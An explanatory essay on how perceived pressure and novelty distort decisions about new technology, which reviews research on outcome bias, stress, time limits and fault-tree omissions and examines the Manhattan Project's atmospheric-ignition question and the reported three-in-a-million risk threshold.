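# Deciding about new technology under pressure: why judgment fails, and whether open deliberation helps

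## What pressure, novelty and open deliberation mean

Organisations sometimes have to decide whether to use a technology before anyone knows from experience how it will behave. For example, a space agency may have to decide whether to fly a part that has behaved oddly on earlier flights, or a company may have to decide whether to release an AI model more capable than any before it. The people deciding often believe they cannot wait, and they cannot list everything that might go wrong. One common proposal is to let outsiders see the evidence and arguments, in the hope that people reason more carefully when others can check their work. One worry is that an audience also creates pressure. "Pressure", "uncertainty" and "openness" need careful use here because each has several meanings in ordinary speech.

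### Perceived pressure

Perceived pressure is the decision-maker's belief that the decision cannot wait. This belief can have four sources. The first is time, as when a launch window is about to close. The second is the stakes: in a war or an epidemic, so much may depend on the result that another month of checking looks irresponsible. The third is rivals, if the decision-maker thinks one of them will get there first. The fourth is other people in the organisation, such as a manager who has promised a date or colleagues who have all agreed already. In practice these sources combine, as when a superior passes down a deadline prompted by a rival's progress.

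The definition concerns a belief, which may be false. The rival, for example, may be years behind. A real deadline that nobody has noticed produces no perceived pressure. The belief alone can do harm. In *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, DeDonno and Demaree (2008) told one group of participants that their time was typically too short for the task and another group that it was typically sufficient, and the first group did worse. Anyone studying a past decision therefore has to find out what the people involved believed and, separately, whether it was true.

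Most perceived pressure amounts to a high estimate of what would be lost by waiting, for instance to run another test. Pressure from superiors is a partial exception, because an engineer who asks for one more test may lose standing with the boss even if the project loses nothing.

### Risk, uncertainty and unknown unknowns

Novelty is the lack of earlier cases from which to estimate what can happen and how likely it is. The usual vocabulary for missing probabilities comes from the American economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" only for situations in which someone knows, by calculation or from past records, how outcomes divide across a group of similar cases. For example, a fire insurer cannot tell whether a particular house will burn this year, but with good records it knows roughly how many in ten thousand will, and can use that figure to set the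 premium.

Uncertainty, in Knight's sense, exists when nobody can assemble a group of similar cases, usually because the situation is close to unique. Knight's example is a manufacturer considering whether to enlarge his factory. The manufacturer can add up costs and guess at demand, but he has no set of sufficiently similar factories from which to calculate the chance that his estimate is wrong.

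He will still put a number on it. Knight insisted that business people form an estimate, then judge how far to trust it, and that their actions depend as much on that confidence as on the estimate. He also conceded that when a person faces a single decision in isolation, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference. Kay (2016), in *Radical uncertainty*, recalls that Milton Friedman disparaged the sharp line between risk and uncertainty in a 1976 book. There is a case for dropping the distinction, since anyone who acts is in effect betting, and a bet implies odds. But it matters where the odds come from. Two estimates of 1% look the same on a slide, even if one is an insurer's and rests on data from thousands of houses, while the other is a project manager's for a machine that nobody has built before and may rest on little except the manager's confidence.

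Risk and uncertainty both concern possibilities that someone has thought of. Unknown unknowns are possibilities that the decision-maker has not thought of and so assigns no probability. In *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) describe a roulette player who knows only the European wheel, with pockets numbered 0 to 36, and sits down at an American one, which has an extra pocket marked 00. The player's odds will be wrong even if the arithmetic for 37 pockets is correct.

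Faulkner and colleagues use "unknown unknown" only for a gap in knowledge that a person does not know exists. The roulette player knows that the next result is unknown but has left one possible result off the list, which has the same effect on the decision. They add that a possibility can also drop off the list because someone considered it and wrongly ruled it out. Europeans used the black swan as a byword for the impossible for many centuries before Dutch explorers found real ones in Western Australia.

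Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase famous at a Pentagon briefing in early 2002. In *Known and Unknown*, he traces it to his work in the late 1990s on a commission on ballistic missile threats. Some members worried that intelligence briefers were treating a lack of information about an activity as a sign that it was not happening. Engineers can make the same mistake about a machine that has shown no fault but has never been run under the conditions that would reveal one.

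People can also leave possibilities off their list simply because they forget them. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count a person as aware of a possibility only if that person could factor it into the decision without more evidence or reflection. By this definition, someone who forgets about health when comparing careers on pay and hours is unaware of a possibility, and so were the early industrialists, who had no notion of a global greenhouse effect. An hour's thought or a colleague's question would remind the first person about health, but no amount of either would have helped the industrialists. Pressure adds to the problem that novelty creates, because it takes away the time people need to remember what they have left out.

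### Judging a decision by what could be known

In the 1920s a moth released in Australia wiped out the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Steele and Stefánsson base a stylised example on this episode. In it, a conservationist asks only whether the moth will eat the cactus, and overlooks the possibility that it will become a pest and eat native plants. The real moth did what people hoped. Someone who knew only that result would call the conservationist's decision good, although the conservationist overlooked perhaps the most dangerous possibility.

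The standard view among decision analysts is that information which arrives only after a decision is irrelevant to that decision's quality. It is fair to judge a decision by what the decision-maker could have known at the time. This test is stricter than considering only what they did know, since it includes evidence that was within reach and worth getting, but more lenient than judging by the outcome. Knight allowed for events so revolutionary and unexpected that they hardly count as errors of judgment.

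People readily accept this standard but have trouble applying it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave participants everything the decision-maker knew, including the probabilities, so the outcome gave no further evidence about the quality of the thinking. In the first of their five experiments, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, the gap averaged 0.70. The researchers asked the last eight participants whether outcomes ought to count.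 Seven said no, but those seven still showed outcome bias.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the text said, so the third experiment used simple money gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. The result was the same. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants gave 7.5 to a man who turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 and won, and −6.5 to a man who made the same choice and lost. They even gave a lower rating to a man who took the certain $200 if the gamble he had declined would have paid off. In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey excluded the ratings of anyone who thought outcomes were relevant, and an average gap of 2.9 points remained.

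The fifth experiment addressed a different worry, that seeing both versions of a case had prompted people to judge by the outcome. Each of 111 students read only one version, in which a fellow student chose between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them. One deck was ordinary and the other had an unknown mix of red and black. When the fellow student started with the unknown deck, then switched, and won both times, 13 participants became more willing to let that student choose again and 1 became less willing. When the student lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 less willing. Yet the student who lost had chosen better, because a loss from the unknown deck is a reason to switch.

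These were students judging strangers on paper, and the first experiment was very small. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people under a plan registered in advance and again found bias in the same direction. People who review real accidents are probably prone to it too.

Outcomes are still some evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey point out that an evaluator who knows only the result may reasonably suspect that a disaster, such as a space-shuttle accident, came from a bad decision. The less an evaluator knows about what the decision-maker knew, the more weight the result deserves. A good record of the evidence and reasons at the time reduces the need to rely on the result.

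### When to test and when to go ahead

An invented example shows how perceived pressure and novelty can each produce a bad decision. A project has a 5% chance of a design flaw. It gains 100 if the design is sound and loses 1,000 if it is flawed. A perfect test is available, but it causes a delay that loses the organisation C. If the test finds a flaw, the organisation drops the project and loses nothing more.

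Going ahead without the test is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 on average. Testing first is worth 0.95 × 100 − C = 95 − C, because the test removes the loss and leaves the gain. Testing is therefore better whenever C is below 50, which is the chance of a flaw multiplied by the loss. The expected gain is the same in both cases, so a larger gain is no reason to skip the test unless the delay would reduce it, and that loss is already part of C.

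Suppose the true C is 20. Testing is then worth 75 and going ahead is worth 45. The table shows how the choice looks to decision-makers who have one or both inputs wrong.

| What the decision-maker believes | Chance of a flaw | C | Going ahead seems worth | Testing seems worth | Apparent best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 5% | 20 | 45 | 75 | Test |
| Pressure inflates the cost of delay | 5% | 60 | 45 | 35 | Go ahead |
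| Novelty hides the chance of a flaw | 1% | 20 | 89 | 79 | Go ahead |
| A milder error of each kind | 3% | 35 | 67 | 62 | Go ahead |

In the last row, neither error alone would stop the decision-maker from testing. They would still test if they put C at 35 but had the right chance of a flaw, or if they put the chance at 3% but had the right C.

Skipping the test is sometimes correct. If C really is 60, going ahead is right, and a critic who demands the test is wrong. The example also assumes a perfect test, but real tests can be useless. In Baron and Hershey's second experiment, a woman had a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician had agreed to treat it at once only if the chance reached 20%. The available X-ray was so inaccurate that a positive result would have raised the chance to only about 17%. No result could have changed their decision, so the physician was right to skip the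 X-ray. Participants rated that decision −1.0 when the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 when she had cancer.

A more serious limitation is that somebody has to think of a flaw before anybody can design a test for it. A flaw nobody has thought of is given a probability of zero in the calculation, so any loss from delay, however small, is enough to rule out testing.

Outcome bias makes the error hard to learn from. If the chance of a flaw is 5%, then 19 times in 20 a manager who skips the test ends up with 100 and a more careful colleague with 80. Someone who judges the two by results will usually promote the manager who made the worse decision.

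### The ways deliberation can be open

Deliberation is open when people outside the deciding group can see its evidence, its reasons or the record of its debate, immediately or later. Publishing only the decision does not meet this definition. Outsiders may see some of these parts but not others. A jury hears evidence in public and announces a verdict, but it deliberates in private and usually gives no reasons. Appeal court judges publish signed reasons but keep their discussions private. A parliament that broadcasts its debates shows who said what, but sometimes not where the real decision was made. An organisation can publish all its test data without naming the engineer who doubted them.

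The audience can be another department, an appointed panel, a regulator or legislature, or the whole public. A wider audience is more likely to include someone who knows of a possibility the deciding group has missed. It is also more likely to include a rival or an enemy, so there can be honest reasons for secrecy about weapons or security flaws.

What outsiders can do depends on when they see the evidence. If they see it before the decision, they can still change it. In the example, they may know of a flaw and correct the 1%, or ask who exactly would lose by a month's wait and correct the 60. Outsiders who see the record ten years later can only judge and learn, though a full record lets them judge the decision by what people knew at the time. Publication can affect what participants say only if they know beforehand that others will see the record. They may then prepare better, or they may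 avoid disagreeing with the group. Openness can also add to the pressure, because missing a publicly announced launch date is more embarrassing than missing one agreed in a meeting.

Internal challenge, meaning criticism of a proposal by people inside the organisation, is separate from openness. A group can appoint a harsh critic without publishing its discussions, or broadcast a meeting in which nobody objects. When an organisation that deliberates in the open decides well, the reason may be internal challenge rather than the presence of an audience.

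## Experiments on stress, haste and unlisted possibilities

Someone who studies a real decision can rarely tell what the same people would have chosen if they had been calm or had another month. An experimenter can get closer to an answer by putting randomly chosen volunteers under pressure and leaving the rest alone. Psychologists have run many such experiments on stress and haste, and fewer on what people do with an incomplete list of causes.

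### How researchers put people under stress

The standard method is the Trier Social Stress Test, in which strangers judge the volunteer's performance. In *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion* (2014), Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues ran the test in groups of four, mostly with students. After a short time to prepare, each participant spent two minutes arguing that they were the best candidate for their dream job and two minutes counting backwards, for example in steps of 17 from 2034. A man and a woman in white coats judged them without reacting, two cameras recorded them, and nobody knew who would go next. The control group read silently and did written sums, and the experimenter assured them that nobody would check their answers.

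In the simpler Cold Pressor Test, volunteers hold a hand in water at 4 °C or below for up to about three minutes. Researchers can also tell volunteers they will soon have to give a speech, and have them do the decision task while they wait.

Under stress, the sympathetic nervous system releases adrenaline and noradrenaline almost immediately, and the heart beats faster. A slower hormonal chain, running from the brain to the adrenal glands, releases cortisol, which peaks about 20 to 40 minutes after the stress begins, according to Pabst, Brand and Wolf (2013). This delay may affect experimental results. Buckert and colleagues cite an experiment by Pabst's group in which people chose more cautiously 5 and 18 minutes after the stress began but took more risks at 28 minutes.

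Some stressors also have stronger effects than others. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024) write in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* that cold water affects cortisol and mood less than the Trier test does. Parslow and Rose (2022) maintain in *Stress and risk* that cold water does not raise cortisol at all unless somebody is watching. Even in the Trier test, 29 of Buckert and colleagues' 55 participants showed no marked rise in cortisol.

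### Stress and risky choices

*Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Starcke and Brand, 2016) combined 32 laboratory studies with 1,829 participants. Dreyer, Stephen and colleagues (2022) summarise its findings in *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions*. Stressed participants took more risks on average, but the difference came from tasks in which taking risks was a losing strategy. The effect size (d) was 0.26 in those tasks and 0.01 in the others. It was 0.19 in studies that induced stress with the Trier test or something similar, and a non-significant 0.09 in those that used cold water.

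The effect size, d, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.26 means that a randomly chosen stressed participant would take more risk than a randomly chosen calm one about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if stress had no effect.

In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks. Two decks bring large wins but larger losses, so staying with them is a losing strategy. The other two bring small wins and leave the player ahead. Players have to discover this by drawing. *Performance Under Stress* describes an experiment by Preston and colleagues in which people who expected to give a speech learned the task more slowly than a control group. Stress may therefore do more to keep people from discovering that a gamble is bad than to make them want to gamble. A project manager affected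 this way would be slow to take in a worrying test result, without feeling reckless.

Mistakes can also look like preferences. Parslow and Rose describe two people who want the same things, one of whom sometimes picks the wrong option by accident. A researcher who only counts safe choices will conclude that the two have different attitudes to risk. Parslow and Rose list 16 earlier stress studies with methods close to their own, only two of which acknowledge this problem. Five found no significant effect of stress. The rest found effects in different directions, often only for a subgroup such as men or people whose cortisol rose.

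Their own experiment had 194 participants and a plan registered in advance. Participants worked through lists of choices between two coin tosses. One toss stayed the same throughout a list, while the other's prize for tails rose with each choice. A consistent person should switch to the improving toss at most once, so Parslow and Rose could treat any switch back as a mistake. They found no significant difference in risk attitudes between stressed and calm participants. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect (a d of 0.47) nine times in ten, but could easily have missed one of 0.26. However, an additional analysis outside the registered plan gave substantial evidence that stress did not change risk attitudes. The result is consistent with Starcke and Brand, because the riskier coin toss was not always the worse bet.

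Buckert and colleagues came closer to testing decisions with missing probabilities. In part of their experiment, a grey patch with a question mark covered some or all of the odds. Stress made no difference to these choices, but the uncertainty was mild by Knight's standards, since participants were told that every hidden probability was equally likely. When participants could see the odds, those whose cortisol had clearly risen (26 people) took more risks to win money. Dreyer and colleagues found nearly the opposite on the Iowa task. Among their 80 students, stressed participants with small rises in cortisol made riskier choices than those with large rises.

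One might also expect stress to make people impatient, so that any delay seems worse. Psychologists measure impatience by offering, for example, €20 now or €40 in a month. The usual formula is SV = A / (1 + kD), where SV is what the delayed amount is worth to the person today, A is that amount, D is the delay, and k is how steeply the person discounts the future. Someone with a k of 1 per month values €40 in a month at 40 / (1 + 1) = €20, and so has no preference between the two offers.

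Forbes and colleagues combined 11 experiments and found no significant effect of stress on choices about when to be paid. The standardised difference was −0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.57 to 0.20), so a moderate effect is still possible. A 2014 meta-analysis by Fields and colleagues had found that stressed people were more impatient, but only a minority of its studies had put people under stress experimentally. These choices also differ from deciding whether to wait for a test, because someone waiting for money already knows what will arrive.

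### Stress and the capacity to think a problem through

A larger body of work measures the mental abilities that people use to make decisions. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined 51 studies with 2,486 participants. Stress reduced working memory, the ability to keep information in mind and update it, by 0.20 standard deviations. In a typical test, participants hear a series of letters and report whether each one matches the letter they heard two or three places earlier. Stress lowered performance by 0.30 standard deviations on demanding versions of such tests and by 0.05 on easier versions, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

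Cognitive flexibility, the ability to drop one rule and take up another, fell by 0.30. The usual example of a test is card sorting in which the correct rule changes and participants have to notice and switch. Only six studies with 280 people measured flexibility, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to twice the estimate.

On tests of inhibition, stress seemed to make people better at holding back a habitual action (0.30) but worse at ignoring distracting information (−0.21). This difference depends on how one classifies the tests. Dang (2017), in a commentary on *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, argued that Shields and colleagues had misclassified several. Shields (2017), in *Response*, defended the classification as the one that earlier research supported.

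Deciding about an unfamiliar machine takes working memory, to keep several possible failures and the evidence on each in mind, and flexibility, to adjust when a result contradicts the plan. Stress impairs both only slightly on average, and individual experiments often fail to detect the effect. *Physical Activity versus Psychological Stress*, for example, reports that stress raised cortisol without changing working memory. Shields and colleagues found that giving people cortisol did not reproduce the effects of stress, although even a fairly small dose raises cortisol four or five times as much as a stressor does. Something else in the stress response must be involved, and cortisol levels are a poor guide to how well a person is thinking.

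Stress may also make people's confidence a poorer guide to whether a given decision is correct, as *Self-Knowledge Dim-Out* reports. If confidence matters as much to action as Knight thought, this could do harm even when people's estimates are no worse than usual.

### What hurried people stop looking at

Haste is easier to study than stress, because an experimenter can set a time limit. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1988), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, asked participants to choose among four gambles on a computer screen. Closed boxes hid the payoffs and probabilities, and a box opened only while the participant held the cursor over it. This let the computer record what people looked at, for how long and in what order. Participants made some choices with no time limit and others with a limit of 15 or 25 seconds.

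With 25 seconds, people mainly worked faster and became somewhat more selective. With 15 seconds, they also changed their method. They worked through gambles one at a time less often, and more often compared all the gambles on a single feature. They spent a larger share of their time on the probabilities and the most important outcome, and neglected the rest.

This was often sensible. Payne and colleagues simulated various ways of choosing and found that, under a tight deadline, simple rules that began with the most important feature did better than a full calculation that ran out of time. But these participants could see the odds, so they had a fair idea of what they could safely skip. With a new technology, the possibilities people skip may include the disaster. In the earlier example of the untested project, a person who looks only at the likeliest outcome sees the gain and never considers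 the much larger loss.

DeDonno and Demaree's experiment showed that a deadline does not have to be real to impair judgment. A false belief about a rival could plausibly have a similar effect on a government or a company, but no card-game experiment has tested this.

### Missing branches

The experiments so far concern possibilities that people could see or discover by playing. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people who judge a system from a fault tree notice when possibilities have been left out. Engineers use these diagrams, which have a branch for each kind of cause, to show how a system can fail. Their tree showed causes of a familiar event, a car failing to start, with six specific branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

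Some participants saw the full tree, while others saw a tree from which the researchers had removed three branches without saying so. Cars could still have the problems on those branches, so their share should have moved to "all other problems". The table gives the average estimates in per cent.

| Branch | Full tree | Starting, ignition and vandalism removed | Battery, fuel and engine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
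| Battery charge | 26 | 43 | – |
| Starting system | 20 | – | 36 |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 | – |
| Ignition system | 14 | – | 34 |
| Other engine problems | 8 | 12 | – |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5 | – | 7 |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 | 23 |
| *What "all other problems" should have received* | *8* | *47* | *61* |

People with the full tree gave 8% to "all other problems" and 39% to the three branches missing from the shorter tree, so people with the shorter tree should have given 47% to "all other problems". They gave it only 14%. They spread most of the rest over the branches they could see, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. Fischhoff and colleagues asked another group to think specifically about how complete the tree was, which raised the figure for "all other problems" but still left it too low. Experienced mechanics did better than other people, but their figure also rose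 by only about half as much as it should have.

*Fault trees* also reports that adding detail to the diagram's branches made little difference. Splitting one branch into two made the problem it described seem more important, although the cars were the same.

These "correct" figures come from other people's estimates, not from repair records, so the experiment shows that people are inconsistent but cannot show which estimate is closer to the truth about cars. Some participants may also have read the remaining labels broadly, for example by counting a faulty starter motor under the battery.

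Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, offer a more general explanation. They suggest that people first divide the probability equally among the categories they see, then adjust too little for what they know. On this view, the split branch gained importance because it started with two shares instead of one. They argue that older explanations, such as listed causes coming to mind more easily, cannot account for the whole effect. Across five studies, the bias shrank as people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. Ofir (2000), in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, likewise found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate when branches were missing, but still did not adjust fully.

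A line marked "other" at the bottom of a list of risks is therefore weak protection against the ones nobody has thought of. A project team may name five ways in which a new machine could fail, add "anything else" and give it 1%, and that figure may depend more on the layout of the page than on what they know about the machine. The people who judged the fault trees were not hurried or frightened, so a calm meeting with plenty of time could make the same mistake.

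### When experience helps

The mechanics did better because they had seen many cars that would not start and had usually found out why. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) explain when such experience deserves trust. Both were psychologists, but Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied professionals who make good decisions quickly, such as fire commanders. Klein found that commanders seldom compared options. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of one response, imagined how it would go and acted unless they foresaw a problem.

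They agreed that such intuition is a form of recognition that depends on two conditions. The situation must contain regular signs of what will happen next, and the person must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fires and sick infants meet these conditions well enough for fire commanders and experienced nurses to notice trouble before they can explain it. People who forecast share prices or long-range political events work without these conditions and develop little real skill, although they may feel just as sure.

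Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who felt patients' tongues to predict which of them would develop typhoid. He was usually right because he was infecting them himself by not washing his hands between patients. A manager who skips tests and gets lucky receives feedback that is almost as misleading.

A new technology meets neither condition. Nobody has learned the warning signs of a machine that has not run before, and there may be only one chance to see how it behaves. Its engineers may have excellent judgment about a weld or a valve but none about how the parts will behave together. Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals often do not know where their skill ends. They feel equally certain within their skill and beyond it. A senior person's confidence is therefore poor evidence about a new technology, and an organisation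 does better to ask which earlier cases it is based on.

### Threatened organisations

Most large decisions involve groups, where individual errors might cancel out or reinforce each other. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* that the errors tend to reinforce each other. In their account, a threatened organisation uses less information and moves control towards the top. Leaders fall back on what they already believe and consult fewer people, while the organisation tightens its rules and budgets. It then does more of what it has practised most. Groupthink, in which a close-knit group stops voicing doubts, is a related idea from the study of foreign-policy failures.

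Staw and colleagues thought rigidity could help against a familiar threat, because the practised response is probably correct and a central command can carry it out quickly. Rigidity does harm when circumstances have changed so much that the old response no longer fits. A technology without precedent creates such circumstances, and a race to build it adds the threat.

The thesis grew out of a review of earlier research, much of it on individuals. Direct tests have only partly supported it, and its claim about information has held up better than its claim about control. Gladstein and Reilly (1985), in *Group Decision Making Under Threat*, varied the level of threat in a management simulation played by groups of business students. Under threat the groups used less information, as the thesis predicts, but control did not become more centralised. Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision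 Making Under Stress*, found that stress made people of both higher and lower status more willing to take in what a partner told them, which also counts against centralisation. Both tests used small temporary groups, whose leaders had no careers or departments to defend.

### From students to senior officials

The typical participant in a stress experiment is a student of about 21 who has a few euros at stake and recovers by the evening. A senior official may be 60, have decades of practice at working under strain, and face the same pressure for months. Shields and colleagues covered only short-lived stress, since experimenters can hardly keep volunteers under stress for months. The official also has staff and written notes, which reduce the load on memory. But the staff may be under the same pressure, and an official who expects to have to justify the decision may think differently for that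 reason alone.

Some evidence suggests that heavier stress does more damage. In the studies that Shields and colleagues combined, the stressors ranged from unpleasant videos to a mock prisoner-of-war experience, and working memory suffered more as they became more severe. However, *Assessment of Changes in Executive Functions and Attention of Cadets* found that military cadets improved on one test of attention and mental control after a parachute jump. The researchers suggest that their test measured simpler skills, which stress may harm less.

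A frightened or overloaded official will probably find it harder to keep several possibilities in mind and to change course. But the experiments don't justify applying an effect of 0.2 or 0.3 to a cabinet meeting, or blaming stress for a particular bad decision just because the people who made it were under pressure. The fault-tree result is safer to apply outside the laboratory, because it did not depend on a stressor and because mechanics made the same mistake as everyone else, even though they repaired such machines for a living.

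## The atomic bomb project: the ignition question and the feared German bomb

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs for the United States in secret. Its scientists feared that Germany would have a bomb before they did, and they had to consider whether the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They began investigating that danger as soon as one of them raised it, but Allied investigators did not establish until late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

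### Teller's question

In July 1942 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley to work out whether an atomic bomb was feasible. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), they included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. Teller was more interested in fusion, in which light nuclei join, and hoped to use the heat of a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. He then asked whether the same heat might ignite the air.

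Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can release energy when they fuse. If the bomb started enough of these reactions to heat the surrounding air and trigger more, they could spread around the world. The hydrogen in seawater raised a similar worry.

Bethe described what happened next in a 1991 interview with the science writer John Horgan, published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Bethe meanwhile calculated how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to get close enough to react. He found it "incredibly unlikely" and soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. Bethe said that at the first test, code-named Trinity, on 16 July 1945, he never thought about the danger and was worried instead that a part he had helped to design would fail.

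Other people seem to have been less sure. Compton recalled in his memoir that he and Oppenheimer had agreed that only further experiments could rule out ignition (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Nobody measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse until the 1950s. When the chemist James Conant, one of the project's overseers, saw the flash at Trinity, he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire. Three months later Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July they had been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to make the earlier test look riskier. But the historian Alex Wellerstein suspects that Bethe had grown tired of the subject and played down the level of concern in 1945 (comment printed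 in Horgan, 2023, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*).

### Energy gained and energy lost

The best-known version of the calculation is LA-602, a secret report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They finished it in August 1946, a year after Trinity, so it cannot have influenced the decision to go ahead. Konopinski and Teller had written an earlier report in 1943, and its reasoning was probably similar.

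Nuclei repel each other because they carry positive charges, so they fuse only if they collide at great speed. In a gas, this requires a very high temperature. In the reaction that most concerned the three physicists, two nitrogen nuclei become a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus and release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), millions of times the energy of a typical chemical reaction between two molecules.

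The products of the reaction fly off and heat other nuclei, which encourages more fusion. They also heat the electrons in the gas. Hot electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and air is so transparent to these X-rays that most of the energy escapes without heating the air nearby. The fire can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation carries it away. Konopinski and his colleagues expressed the margin as a safety factor:

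safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

If the factor is above 1, the hot region cools and the reaction dies out.

The three physicists lacked measurements, so they exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. For example, they assumed that fast nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched, and that every reaction would release the full 17.7 MeV. The factor still stayed above 1 at every temperature. Its lowest value was about 1.6, at which point fusion would replace about 63% of the energy the air was losing. According to Wellerstein, the physicists found that value uncomfortably low given the uncertainties.

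Air would have to reach about 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees Celsius, for the margin to become so thin. A nuclear explosion heats it to only a few million degrees, according to Wiescher and Langanke. Konopinski and his colleagues estimated that a bomb that could heat enough air to the dangerous temperature would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Even then, the X-rays passing through so much hot air would take extra energy from the electrons, in a process called Compton scattering, and cool the air faster.

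Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still asked for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. They could not quite rule out that air might burn in some more complex way. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked a group under the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the calculation from first principles. Breit's group improved the method and reached essentially the same conclusion. Physicists at Oak Ridge, another of the project's sites, then measured the reaction and found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told these experimenters directly why the measurements mattered.

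In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory went over the question again after a magazine article revived it. They concluded in *LLL comments on The Ultimate Catastrophe* that it was "completely impossible" for the air or the sea to burn in this way.

### The reported threshold of three in a million

Many accounts say that Compton set a limit on the risk he would accept. That limit comes from an article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him for *The American Weekly* in 1959, fourteen years after Trinity. As the magazine Nautilus retells it, Compton decided that the project should continue only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and the scientists' estimate was just under that. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

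There are good reasons to doubt the story. Bethe later wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance of ignition at all. The safety factor of 1.6 in LA-602 is a ratio of energies, and there is no obvious way to turn it into a probability of three in a million. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival, quotes Compton's own recollection, which contains no number. Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run a chance of ending humanity, which sounds more like a refusal to accept any risk than a willingness to accept a small one.

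If Compton did set such a limit, it was not strict. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, and a three-in-a-million chance of killing all of them amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting anyone born later.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A calculation of risk is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, its authors have estimated the chance of catastrophe on the assumption that their argument is sound. If X stands for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the total risk is

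P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "if", so P(X | A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The second half of the sum is the risk left over when the argument is flawed, which the report's own estimate cannot include.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The risk from a flawed argument is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. The table shows how the total risk changes with other guesses if the report's figure stays the same.

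| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is flawed | Approximate total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 100 in a million |

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. Physicists have made mistakes too. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its safety argument. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but people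 could only ever observe a planet that had survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it looks. The risk was still tiny after they corrected the argument.

The main objection is that the leftover term is a guess. In the table, the total ranges from 2 in a billion to 100 in a million even though the physics is the same. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea how likely a catastrophe would be if the argument against it fails. A critic could use the same method to block almost any experiment by choosing a large enough number.

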